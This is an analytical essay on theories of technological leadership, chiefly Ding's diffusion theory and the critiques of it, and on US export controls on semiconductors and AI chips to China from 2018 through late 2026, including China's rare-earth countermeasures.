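On this test, military usefulness alone does not make an asset strategic. The American army relies on the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily make or buy an equivalent. Ding and Dafoe think that American officials repeatedly misjudged which assets were strategic during the rivalry with Japan, and that the officials' measures did not achieve what they had promised.

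The formula cannot settle such disputes by itself, as its inventors acknowledge. It includes no method for measuring the three factors, so an official who wants to protect an industry can give that industry high scores. But the official must at least say which factor makes the industry strategic, and critics can then check that claim. For semiconductors, some economists have questioned whether private firms underinvest at all.

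### Ding's diffusion theory

Jeffrey Ding went further in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, arguing that the technologies that change which country leads the world economy are too broad for any one country to monopolise. These are general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have many uses and work together with other inventions. They raise productivity across many industries after a long period of adoption.

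Ding argues that the winner is the country that spreads such a technology through its whole economy fastest, even if another country invented it. How fast a country does this depends mainly on what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training systems that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to particular industries. The leading-sector theory instead emphasizes a few outstanding scientists and the most advanced laboratories.

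Adopting a general-purpose technology more widely than a challenger can benefit a leader more than a monopoly in a new industry. Suppose the monopoly gives the leader extra income worth 2 percent of its output each year, until rivals catch up after thirty years. Suppose also that a general-purpose technology raises productivity growth by 1 percentage point a year in any industry that adopts it. If industries making up 60 percent of the leader's economy adopt it, and only 20 percent of the challenger's, the technology adds 0.4 percentage points more to the leader's annual growth than to the challenger's. This advantage is worth more than the monopoly by the fifth year, and after thirty years the leader's output relative to the challenger's is almost 13 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

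If the gap in adoption is only 5 percentage points, the advantage after thirty years is 1.5 percent, and the monopoly is worth more throughout. So Ding's theory depends on large, lasting differences in how widely countries use the same technology. He looks for such differences in three industrial revolutions, which reviewers discuss in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

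In the first, Britain mechanised many industries, not only cotton. It had many mechanics and engineers, some of whom learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. Associations connected them with scientists and businessmen. This case does little to distinguish between the two theories, because Britain also led in inventing the machines.

The second case, in the late nineteenth century, is more informative. German firms dominated the chemical industry and Germany had excellent scientists, so the leading-sector theory seems to predict a German lead. But the United States pulled ahead. Ding attributes this to its wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts, and to the way many American industries adopted basic chemical processes. Thompson's list avoids this problem by naming the United States as the leader in chemicals, which suggests that supporters of the theory can disagree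 about who led a sector. The United States also had more people and far more land than Germany, which could explain much of its lead.

Japan is Ding's third case and his best evidence. It led in memory chips and consumer electronics, so under the leading-sector theory it should have challenged the United States for economic leadership. Ding compares growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. In the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that Japan kept pace with the United States in the industries that produced information technology but fell far behind in those that used it intensively.

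This comparison is better evidence than Japan's slow overall growth, because the financial crash of the early 1990s might be expected to hurt both kinds of industry, but the gap appeared mainly in one. The crash could still explain part of the gap if banks and shops suffered more than electronics exporters and cut their spending on computers.

Ding also tested statistically, across a larger group of countries, whether those better at training software engineers used computers more. Drezner accepts that the book's quantitative evidence supports the theory. But this test covers only the link between skills and adoption. It does not show that adoption changes which state is strongest, or compare widespread adoption with a monopoly on invention. Computer use could also be what leads countries to train software engineers, since those that use computers more have more reason to do so.

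### The reviewers' objections

David Kang, a contributor to the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because it had too few people. He puts its population at about a third of America's, though it was closer to half. He also blames complacency and a failure to reform. Japan's economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019, and he calculates that 3 percent growth would have made it nearly twice as large.

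Ding replies that the challenge was real. He writes that in the early 1990s Japanese output per head peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and total output reached 71 percent. The strong yen evidently inflated the second figure, since Japan had half as many people and, at 85 percent of American output per head, would have produced only a little over 40 percent of American output. Kang's point about population therefore stands, but it does not explain why Japanese firms used computers less productively.

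The same difficulty affects their disagreement about China. Kang notes that China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of American output per head to have an economy of the same size. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's total output is only about 65 percent of America's, so it has further to go than Japan did. That figure is again calculated at exchange rates, and estimates that adjust for lower prices in China put its output above America's.

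Drezner's main complaint is that the theory works only in hindsight. Officials need to identify general-purpose technologies decades before the benefits appear. Ding admits that nobody can forecast this perfectly but points to a method developed by Sergio Petralia, who searches patents for a technology's vocabulary and counts how many fields use it. In the interview, Ding suggests a simpler comparison. AI is more general than electric vehicles because it is changing how companies make and run them, while they are not changing AI.

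Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics". He argued in *Technological change and international relations* (2019) that new technology always creates winners and losers, who then try to influence governments. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, also writing in the roundtable, give the example of American politicians who tried to block renewable energy. They add that Ding identifies good training systems by their results and does not say in advance what such a system looks like.

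Ding largely concedes this. He suggests that decentralised countries may be better at training engineers because they can respond faster to changing demand. Drezner made a similar argument in 2001. Ding also observes that the benefits of wide adoption are spread thinly over many people, so few lobby for it, whereas a policy for one industry has an obvious group of supporters. This may explain why governments keep adopting leading-sector policies even if Ding is right that they do not work.

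Wei and Solingen also criticise Ding for concentrating on what happens inside each country. *Technological Change and the International System* gives this criticism some support, arguing that competition between states makes their political leaders more willing to adopt new technology because they fear becoming vulnerable. If so, a leading state that puts pressure on a challenger may speed up the adoption that Ding considers decisive.

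In Ding's theory, engineers are central because people have to adapt each general-purpose technology to each industry. If AI systems can do much of that work, a country may need fewer trained people to adopt them. Access to the best systems and the computers that run them would then matter more, and an advantage in invention might spread through the economy much faster than it did with electricity.

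### What each theory recommends

The theories support different policies for a leader that sees a rival gaining:

| Theory | What threatens the leader | What the leader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Leading sectors | A rival that is first to develop the next major industry | Fund advanced research and keep the results from rivals |
| Kennedy and Lim's innovation imperative | A challenger that has to innovate to keep growing | Restrict some technology, but rely more on investment, as Kennedy argues |
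| Strategic assets | A rival's gains in assets that score high on all three factors | Support producers, encourage sharing or find other suppliers, depending on the externality |
| Diffusion | A rival that uses a general-purpose technology more widely | Train engineers and help ordinary firms adopt the technology |

Ding sees American limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China as leading-sector thinking. He would put more effort into spreading AI through the American economy, and he calls it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students who add to the supply of AI engineers. In 2024 he judged the United States better placed than China to spread AI widely. He thought Communist Party control would make it harder for China to do so, because small and medium-sized businesses adopt such technologies in response to markets rather than orders.

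Restrictions could still make sense under Ding and Dafoe's formula if a chip is a chokepoint, or if its military uses matter more than its effect on growth. Ding's theory is mainly about economic productivity, but a weapon can help a rival win a war without making its economy more productive.

The leading-sector and diffusion theories differ most clearly on a country that leads in new industries but lags in using general-purpose technology. China may be such a country. Kennedy lists leading Chinese firms in electric vehicles, drones and batteries, and Thompson expects the next lead economy to pioneer new sources of energy. Under the leading-sector theory, these industries should lift China's whole economy and bring it closer to economic leadership. Ding expects them to do little for long-term growth outside transport.

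Comparing productivity growth in the industries that use new technology with growth in the industries that make it would help test these theories. If China kept gaining on the United States in overall productivity while its ordinary firms were slow to adopt AI and software, Ding would be wrong. If Chinese manufacturers dominated new industries but the rest of the economy fell behind, as happened in Japan, that would be evidence against the leading-sector theory. If American companies kept inventing the best AI systems but Chinese firms used AI more widely and became more productive as a result, guarding the inventions would not have protected the American lead.

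## American restrictions on China's technology, 2018 to 2024

For nearly forty years before 2018, American governments followed a policy they called engagement, encouraging trade, investment and scientific exchange with China in the hope that a richer China would become more open and accept the existing international order. Schutte thinks this served American interests well at the time. American companies gained cheap labour, shoppers gained cheap goods, and China lent much of what it earned back to the United States at low interest rates. He cites an estimate that final production in China accounted for only 1.8 percent of the price of a $300 iPhone. But Chinese firms were also learning, as Gilpin had expected of firms in host countries.

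Export licensing was permissive too. The Congressional Research Service (2021) notes that officials routinely waived licences for controlled goods intended for civilian use, including microelectronics. Annual American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

By 2018 many people in Washington regarded engagement with China as a mistake. *Technological Competition and China*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, dismissed as wishful thinking the expectation that China would inevitably become a market democracy. It blamed the tension on how China had risen, not on the rise itself. China's policy of military-civil fusion aimed to put commercial technology to military use, which made promises of civilian use much less reliable.

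In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, Robert Lighthizer, completed an investigation into how China obtained American technology. He concluded that China used joint-venture rules and licensing procedures to press American companies to hand over their technology. His office estimated the harm at a minimum of $50 billion a year, according to King & Spalding's *Section 301 Investigation Update*. Lighthizer had helped shape the Reagan administration's trade policy towards Japan, and tariffs were again an early response, though they tax imports from a rival and do not directly limit exports to it.

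In August 2018, Congress gave export controls a permanent legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act. The previous law had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The new act required the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed controls, and to review licensing for countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

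### ZTE and Huawei

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, had admitted to illegally sending American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had broken its settlement and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump had the ban lifted after China's leader, Xi Jinping, asked him to look into it. ZTE paid another $1 billion.

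By 2012 Huawei was the world's biggest maker of telecommunications equipment. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may supply only with a licence. The department's stated reason was that Huawei had violated sanctions on Iran. Several governments also feared that China could spy through Huawei's equipment in new mobile networks.

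The listing left a large gap, because Huawei designed its own chips and had them made in Taiwan by TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker. In 2020 the Commerce Department closed the gap by expanding its foreign direct product rule to require an American licence for chips made abroad for Huawei with American machines or software. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. European governments had successfully resisted a similar American claim of authority over their companies in the Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982, but TSMC was in a weaker position because it could not run an advanced factory without American equipment.

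The restrictions were severe for Huawei's most advanced products but much looser for the rest. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. The Commerce Department never put Honor on its restricted list, so Honor could buy American chips again under its new owners. Officials also reportedly approved licences for more than $100 billion of sales to Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in the six months to April 2021.

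### How a chokepoint works

A year before the TSMC decision, *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explained where this kind of power comes from. Farrell and Newman argue that economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, whereas many writers had expected globalisation to spread power widely because every country would depend on many others. A newcomer gains most by joining the network that others already use, and a supplier with many customers learns faster and has lower costs. SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, grew from about 500 firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in 2016. The banks that founded it wanted efficient payments and did not set out to give governments a weapon.

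A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs agencies and laws that let it use its authority. If the hubs are in several countries, their governments have to act together.

Farrell and Newman's main cases are SWIFT and the internet, but their argument also fits the chip industry well. Research costs are enormous and experience is a large advantage, so only a few firms survive at each stage of production.

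| Stage | Main suppliers of the most advanced products | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
| Manufacturing | TSMC; Samsung | Taiwan; South Korea |

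The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. These machines contain American components, including a light source developed in San Diego. The United States therefore has some authority over almost every stage of chipmaking, but it needs Dutch and Japanese help to cut China off from the equipment completely. No single government could block oil sales in this way, because oil has too many sellers.

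Farrell and Newman also warned that states stay in a network only while they gain more from it than they lose. Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables before the First World War, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication. Farrell and Newman thought the ZTE ban had already led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

### The largest possible lead

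American policy had traditionally aimed to keep rivals a fixed distance behind, so officials allowed exports of older versions as the best technology improved. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, abandoned this approach in a speech on 16 September 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He described it as a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, and said the country now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

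Keeping China a fixed number of chip generations behind has very different results over time from holding it to a fixed level of performance. Suppose the best chips double in performance every two years. If a rule keeps China two generations behind, American chips stay four times as good. If the United States instead sets a performance limit at today's best chip and never raises it, American chips will be four times as good after four years, sixteen times after eight and thirty-two times after ten. This assumes that China cannot make better chips itself, so a fixed limit also requires restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

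Sullivan justified the change on the grounds that many other technologies, from drug discovery to weapons, depend on computing. He also said the controls that the United States and its allies had imposed on Russia earlier that year showed that export controls could wear down a rival's military strength over time, as well as prevent it from acquiring particular things. In Mastanduno's terms, the change moved American policy some way from a strategic embargo towards economic warfare, though only in a few technologies.

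### The rules of October 2022 and their revisions

The Commerce Department published the new rules on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes their aims in layers: to cut China off from the chips used for AI and supercomputers, the tools needed to make such chips, and the components needed to make the tools. The rules also barred American citizens and residents from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, which led many American engineers to leave their jobs in China.

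| Date | Product | Main threshold for control |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | AI chips | Processing score of 4,800 or more, and data transfer of 600 gigabytes a second or more |
| October 2022 | Equipment for chip factories | Factory makes logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more |
| October 2023 | AI chips | Score of 4,800 or more; or 1,600 or more with a score per square millimetre of at least 5.92 |
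| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | More than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre |

A chip's processing score is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI systems, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit. It also transfers data to other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the threshold for transfer speed.

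A chip needed a licence only if it met both thresholds, so Nvidia reduced the transfer speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It did the same with its newer and much faster H100 to make the H800. Both chips could calculate as fast as the originals and were worse only at exchanging data, which matters when thousands of chips train one system together.

The October 2023 revision dropped the transfer threshold, which brought both chips under control. It also added a threshold for the processing score per square millimetre, so that companies could not get around the controls by linking many smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a processing score of 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's. But this score understated the H20's usefulness, because the chip had faster memory than the original H100, and memory speed matters a great deal for running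 a finished AI system.

In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory sold separately, which Chinese firms needed for their own AI chips, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Each revision closed a gap that companies had found in the previous one, but took about a year. President Trump later loosened the limits, and in December 2025 announced that Nvidia could sell China its more powerful H200 chip, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

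### Dutch and Japanese participation

At first the October 2022 rules put American equipment makers at a disadvantage, because foreign competitors could still sell to China. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had kept ASML from shipping extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines there since 2019. But ASML still sold deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older kind that can make fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes the finest layers several times.

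The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines in September. Chinese companies stocked up before the controls took effect and, afterwards, under licences that remained valid. In the first half of 2024, China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales.

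Unlike CoCom's members, these governments had no standing committee to agree on what to control, and each had to act under its own law. *U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) examines how hard it is to align those laws with what the United States wants. The December 2024 rules gave allies an incentive to align, because they applied American controls to more foreign-made equipment but exempted countries whose own policies matched.

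### The CHIPS and Science Act

Denial was one of four parts of Sullivan's strategy, alongside investment, attracting skilled people and working with allies. Biden had signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, two months before the export rules. It provided $52 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion to build and equip factories in the United States, and added a 25 percent tax credit for such investment. This support far exceeded what the government had spent on SEMATECH, the chip research consortium of the 1980s.

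The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was meant to reduce American dependence on chips made in Taiwan, whereas the export rules exploited China's dependence on foreign technology. American firms led in chip design but relied on Taiwan to manufacture the most advanced chips, and a war there could have stopped production. The act also aimed to slow China's chip industry, since companies that took its subsidies had to limit their expansion in China for ten years.

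Factories take years to build, so the act had changed little by the end of 2024. TSMC had just begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and most other large projects were unfinished. Sullivan said in his speech that the act authorised the largest one-year percentage increase in basic research funding in seventy years, and that Congress now had to appropriate the money. Kennedy has pointed out that Congress provided much less than it had authorised. Restrictions cost the government almost nothing to impose, which may be why it moved faster on them.

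### Delay

The best-known evidence on how far the controls delayed China is Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released in August 2023 while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. SMIC had made the phone's main chip with a 7-nanometre process. The number names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers indicate more advanced generations. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed.

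The chip was less of a breakthrough than it seemed. TSMC had introduced its own 7-nanometre process in 2018, also without EUV machines. Huawei's best phone of 2020 had contained a 5-nanometre chip made by TSMC, so three years after losing TSMC as a supplier, Huawei was still a generation behind its own earlier phone. Analysts had also found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, so SMIC had developed the process before the October rules.

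Yet SMIC's own record shows no clear sign of delay up to 2023. It began making 14-nanometre chips in 2019, about four years after TSMC reached a comparable stage, and was four to five years behind at 7 nanometres. The restrictions were likely to have a greater effect at later stages. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018 but never received it, and without one, each finer generation needs more exposures, which take longer and ruin more chips. Raimondo told Congress in September 2023 that she had seen no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips in large quantities.

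The evidence from AI is just as hard to interpret. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, trained on H800s, that performed about as well as leading American ones. The United States had allowed Nvidia to sell those chips for a year, so DeepSeek's success is better evidence of the gap in the 2022 rules than of what a tight embargo could do. DeepSeek's engineers also found ways around the H800's slow data transfer, which suggests that a moderate restriction can lead a rival to become more efficient. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

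### The cost to American firms

Economists led by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York measured the cost to American suppliers in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han et al., 2024). They matched the dates on which the Commerce Department had put Chinese organisations on its control lists with data on which firms sell to which. They then compared American suppliers of the listed firms with suppliers of similar size in the same industry that sold only to other Chinese customers.

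| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price over 20 days, beyond what market movements predict | −2.5% |
| Market value | −$857 million per firm; about −$130 billion for 156 firms |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employment | −6.6% |
| New Chinese customers | −60% to −68% |
| Number of American customers | No significant change |

Suppliers also became 50 to 75 percent more likely to end relations with Chinese customers that were not on any list. They may have feared that these customers would resell the goods or be listed next. In the three years after a listing, suppliers did not find enough new buyers at home or in allied countries to replace those they had lost.

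The trade war is unlikely to explain these losses, because tariffs also affected the similar exporters used for comparison. The $130 billion figure is less reliable, since it multiplies an average by the number of firms and reflects what investors expected in the first few weeks. The share-price data also end in 2022, so they mostly capture the effect of listing particular companies and little of the effect of the broader limits that began that October. Demand for AI later raised Nvidia's value by far more than $130 billion, though Nvidia might have gained still more with full access to China.

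The cost to American firms is well established, but it is less clear whether the lost sales also reduced research and so weakened American innovation. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending, and their published results do not cover research spending.

### Substitution

The same study found that the listed Chinese firms lost American suppliers but formed new relations with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue rose at foreign companies that already supplied them, especially those in countries allied with the United States. These data count suppliers but do not measure the quality of the goods, so a Chinese firm that replaces an American machine with a worse Chinese one appears to have adjusted completely.

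In research cited by Crosignani and colleagues, Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used American and Chinese patents to track how much each country's technology relied on the other's. They found evidence that the controls had encouraged Chinese firms to innovate in ways that depended less on American technology. But Chinese local governments had long paid companies to file patents, so a rise in patents does not necessarily mean a comparable rise in valuable inventions.

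Critics conclude that the controls sped up the self-sufficiency they were meant to prevent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had an interest in selling to China, said in May 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) replies that Chinese leaders had made a domestic chip industry a top priority, and spent heavily on it, before anyone contemplated the controls. The dates support him, since China adopted its national chip policy in 2014, aiming to lead the world at every stage of the supply chain by 2030.

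But Sullivan's reply shows only that the controls did not start the effort. They may still have sped it up by giving Chinese equipment makers customers that subsidies alone had not attracted.

Export restrictions can delay China's progress at first and later help Chinese suppliers replace American ones. Suppose a Chinese machine is 70 percent as good as an American one, and both improve by 4 percent a year while Chinese factories buy American. The Chinese machine never catches up. If the United States stops sales and the new customers raise Chinese improvement to 8 percent a year, the factories have worse machines than they could have bought from America for more than nine years, and better ones after that. By then the United States has lost both the market and the chokepoint. A government might accept this exchange if it expects the next decade to decide who leads in AI, but probably should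 not if it expects the contest to last fifty years.

### Containment or a small yard

Biden's officials defended the controls as a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few sensitive technologies and open trade in the rest. Sullivan still considers this the best approach and says relaxing the limits on advanced computing would voluntarily give up a decisive advantage. McGuire (2025), a former White House official, told Congress in *Export Control Loopholes* that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were among the most powerful tools the United States had. Sullivan also accepts Ding's argument that a country has to use its inventions widely, and he says policy must combine this with controls.

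The Chinese government saw the controls as an attempt to hold the whole country back. It filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States answered that trade judges should not review national security decisions. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". Lamb (2022), writing on the website of the state broadcaster CGTN, attributed the American strategy to a Cold War mentality.

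Chinese scholars mostly shared the government's view of American motives, though some were more worried about the outcome. Wang Jisi of Peking University wrote in 2021 that most Chinese observers believed fear and envy were driving the United States to contain China in every way it could. In January 2022 his institute published a study of technological decoupling that concluded that both countries would lose and that China would probably lose more. The study soon disappeared from the institute's website.

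Sullivan answered in April 2023 that the controls were not a "technology blockade" and were narrowly aimed at military uses. Trade in most goods did continue, reaching a record of about $690 billion in 2022, so China was far less isolated than the Soviet bloc had been under CoCom. But the same chips train military and commercial AI systems, so restricting them limits both. A government that wants the largest possible lead in computing also has to slow its rival's civilian industry. The Chinese reading is therefore largely right about advanced computing, though wrong about trade as a whole.

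China also had little reason to rely on the American promise to restrict only a "small yard" of technologies. This was the commitment problem in reverse, since the United States, as the leader, could not bind itself or a later president to leave the list unchanged. Between 2022 and 2024, the controls grew to cover slower chips, memory and some equipment that factories also use for older products.

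China also began to use chokepoints of its own. In August 2023 it started requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, radar and night-vision equipment. China produced about 98 percent of the world's raw gallium. In December 2024, the day after the last of these American revisions, it banned the sale of both metals to the United States.

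## Bargaining over chips and minerals, January 2025 to December 2026

Although China's ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States did little to change American policy, the rare earth controls it imposed four months later changed that policy by the summer of 2025. American officials had usually treated export controls as a non-negotiable security matter, but from that spring the two governments bargained over chips and minerals together.

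### The worldwide chip rule and the H20

In its last full week in office, the Biden administration tried to stop Chinese companies from getting restricted chips through other countries. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let eighteen close allies buy freely and kept the ban on countries under an American arms embargo. Most other countries would each have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027.

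In May 2025, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports.

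The administration was at first stricter about direct sales. In April 2025 it told Nvidia to get a licence before selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The administration reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese magnets, and also argued that selling China older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

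By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20, saying that it might contain hidden controls. Nvidia denied this, but sold very few of the chips. Lutnick's argument depended on China buying whatever the United States allowed, but the Chinese government was willing to go without some useful chips to keep customers for its own chipmakers.

### Rare earths and the 2025 truce

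Rare earths are seventeen metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in car motors, wind turbines and missiles. They are not especially scarce, but separating them is difficult and polluting. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 China refined about 91 percent of the rare earths used in magnets and made about 94 percent of the magnets.

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of magnets.

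The two governments agreed in May to cut tariffs that had reached 145 percent on Chinese goods and 125 percent on American ones. The United States then accused China of withholding export licences for magnets, and it restricted sales to China of chip-design software, aircraft engine parts and ethane. After talks in London in June, China issued more licences, and the United States lifted those restrictions and allowed sales of the H20 chip to China.

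A second round began on 29 September, when the Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths. It also claimed authority over some foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This claim copied the method the United States had used against Huawei in 2020.

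Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, but on 30 October he and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a truce. Each government suspended its latest restrictions for a year, the United States halved one of its tariffs, and China promised to buy soybeans. China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026. It kept the April licensing system, so it could still slow rare-earth shipments without announcing new restrictions.

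### The H200 and the meetings of 2026

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, more than six times that of the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. American policy had therefore returned to something like the "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned in 2022, which let China buy chips a generation or so behind the best.

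Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026.

| Meeting | Main results |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A framework for "strategic stability"; a joint Board of Trade; a Chinese pledge to buy Boeing aircraft |
| Washington, 24 September | A dialogue on AI; tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country; a two-month extension of the truce |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | An agreement to draw up an action plan |

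The September meeting left most hard questions unresolved, including technology competition, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The tariff cuts covered goods that neither government considered sensitive, such as American hair products and Chinese toys (Scripps News, *US and China release $60 billion nonsensitive product lists for tariff cuts*, 2026). The truce had been due to end on 10 November and now runs until 10 January 2027.

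Both governments continued to impose restrictions between meetings. Seth's *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (2026) reports that in June China added ten American companies to its export control list and barred 46 from government contracts. In August China tightened export controls on drones and their components, in response to what China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) calls a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies.

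The November meeting decided little. China's Foreign Ministry gave no details or timetable for the action plan, and its account did not mention rare earths, chip controls or the truce, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026, but it had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods, and its rare-earth shipments were still far below pre-trade-war levels.

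Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China had learned to keep its promises step by step instead of all at once. This is a sensible response to a commitment problem. If China delivers a promise worth 12 in one go, the United States can take all 12 and then impose new restrictions. If China delivers 1 a month, the United States gains at most 1 by breaking the agreement and loses the remaining deliveries. But the tactic also lets China withhold most of what it promised for as long as it likes.

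### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use American chips they could not buy, by renting time over the internet on chips in countries such as Malaysia. This was legal because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export. BIS confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

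On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States moved to restrict this practice. The new rule has several parts:

- Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of those companies.
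- Overseas data centres that serve such companies must identify their end users. Those already providing more than the set amount have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports.

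The limit is a total processing score of 12 million, about that of 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained the model it released in December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, whose combined score was about 32 million. The limit would have prevented DeepSeek from renting that many chips in one overseas data centre without a licence. A company cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among connected data centres, because the rule counts them together.

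A large exemption covers the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and videos. It may be hard to enforce, since the same chips can recommend videos one day and train a language model the next. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the government can penalise countries that tolerate evasion, including by restricting imports. CoCom had no such power over its members.

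The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American officials suspect it of diverting some of the chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. A Justice Department criminal investigation continues, and Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws.

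In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said publicly that four government agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department, which was responsible for the decision, had not. In its press release announcing the new rule, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened before. Trump said that one department wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable.

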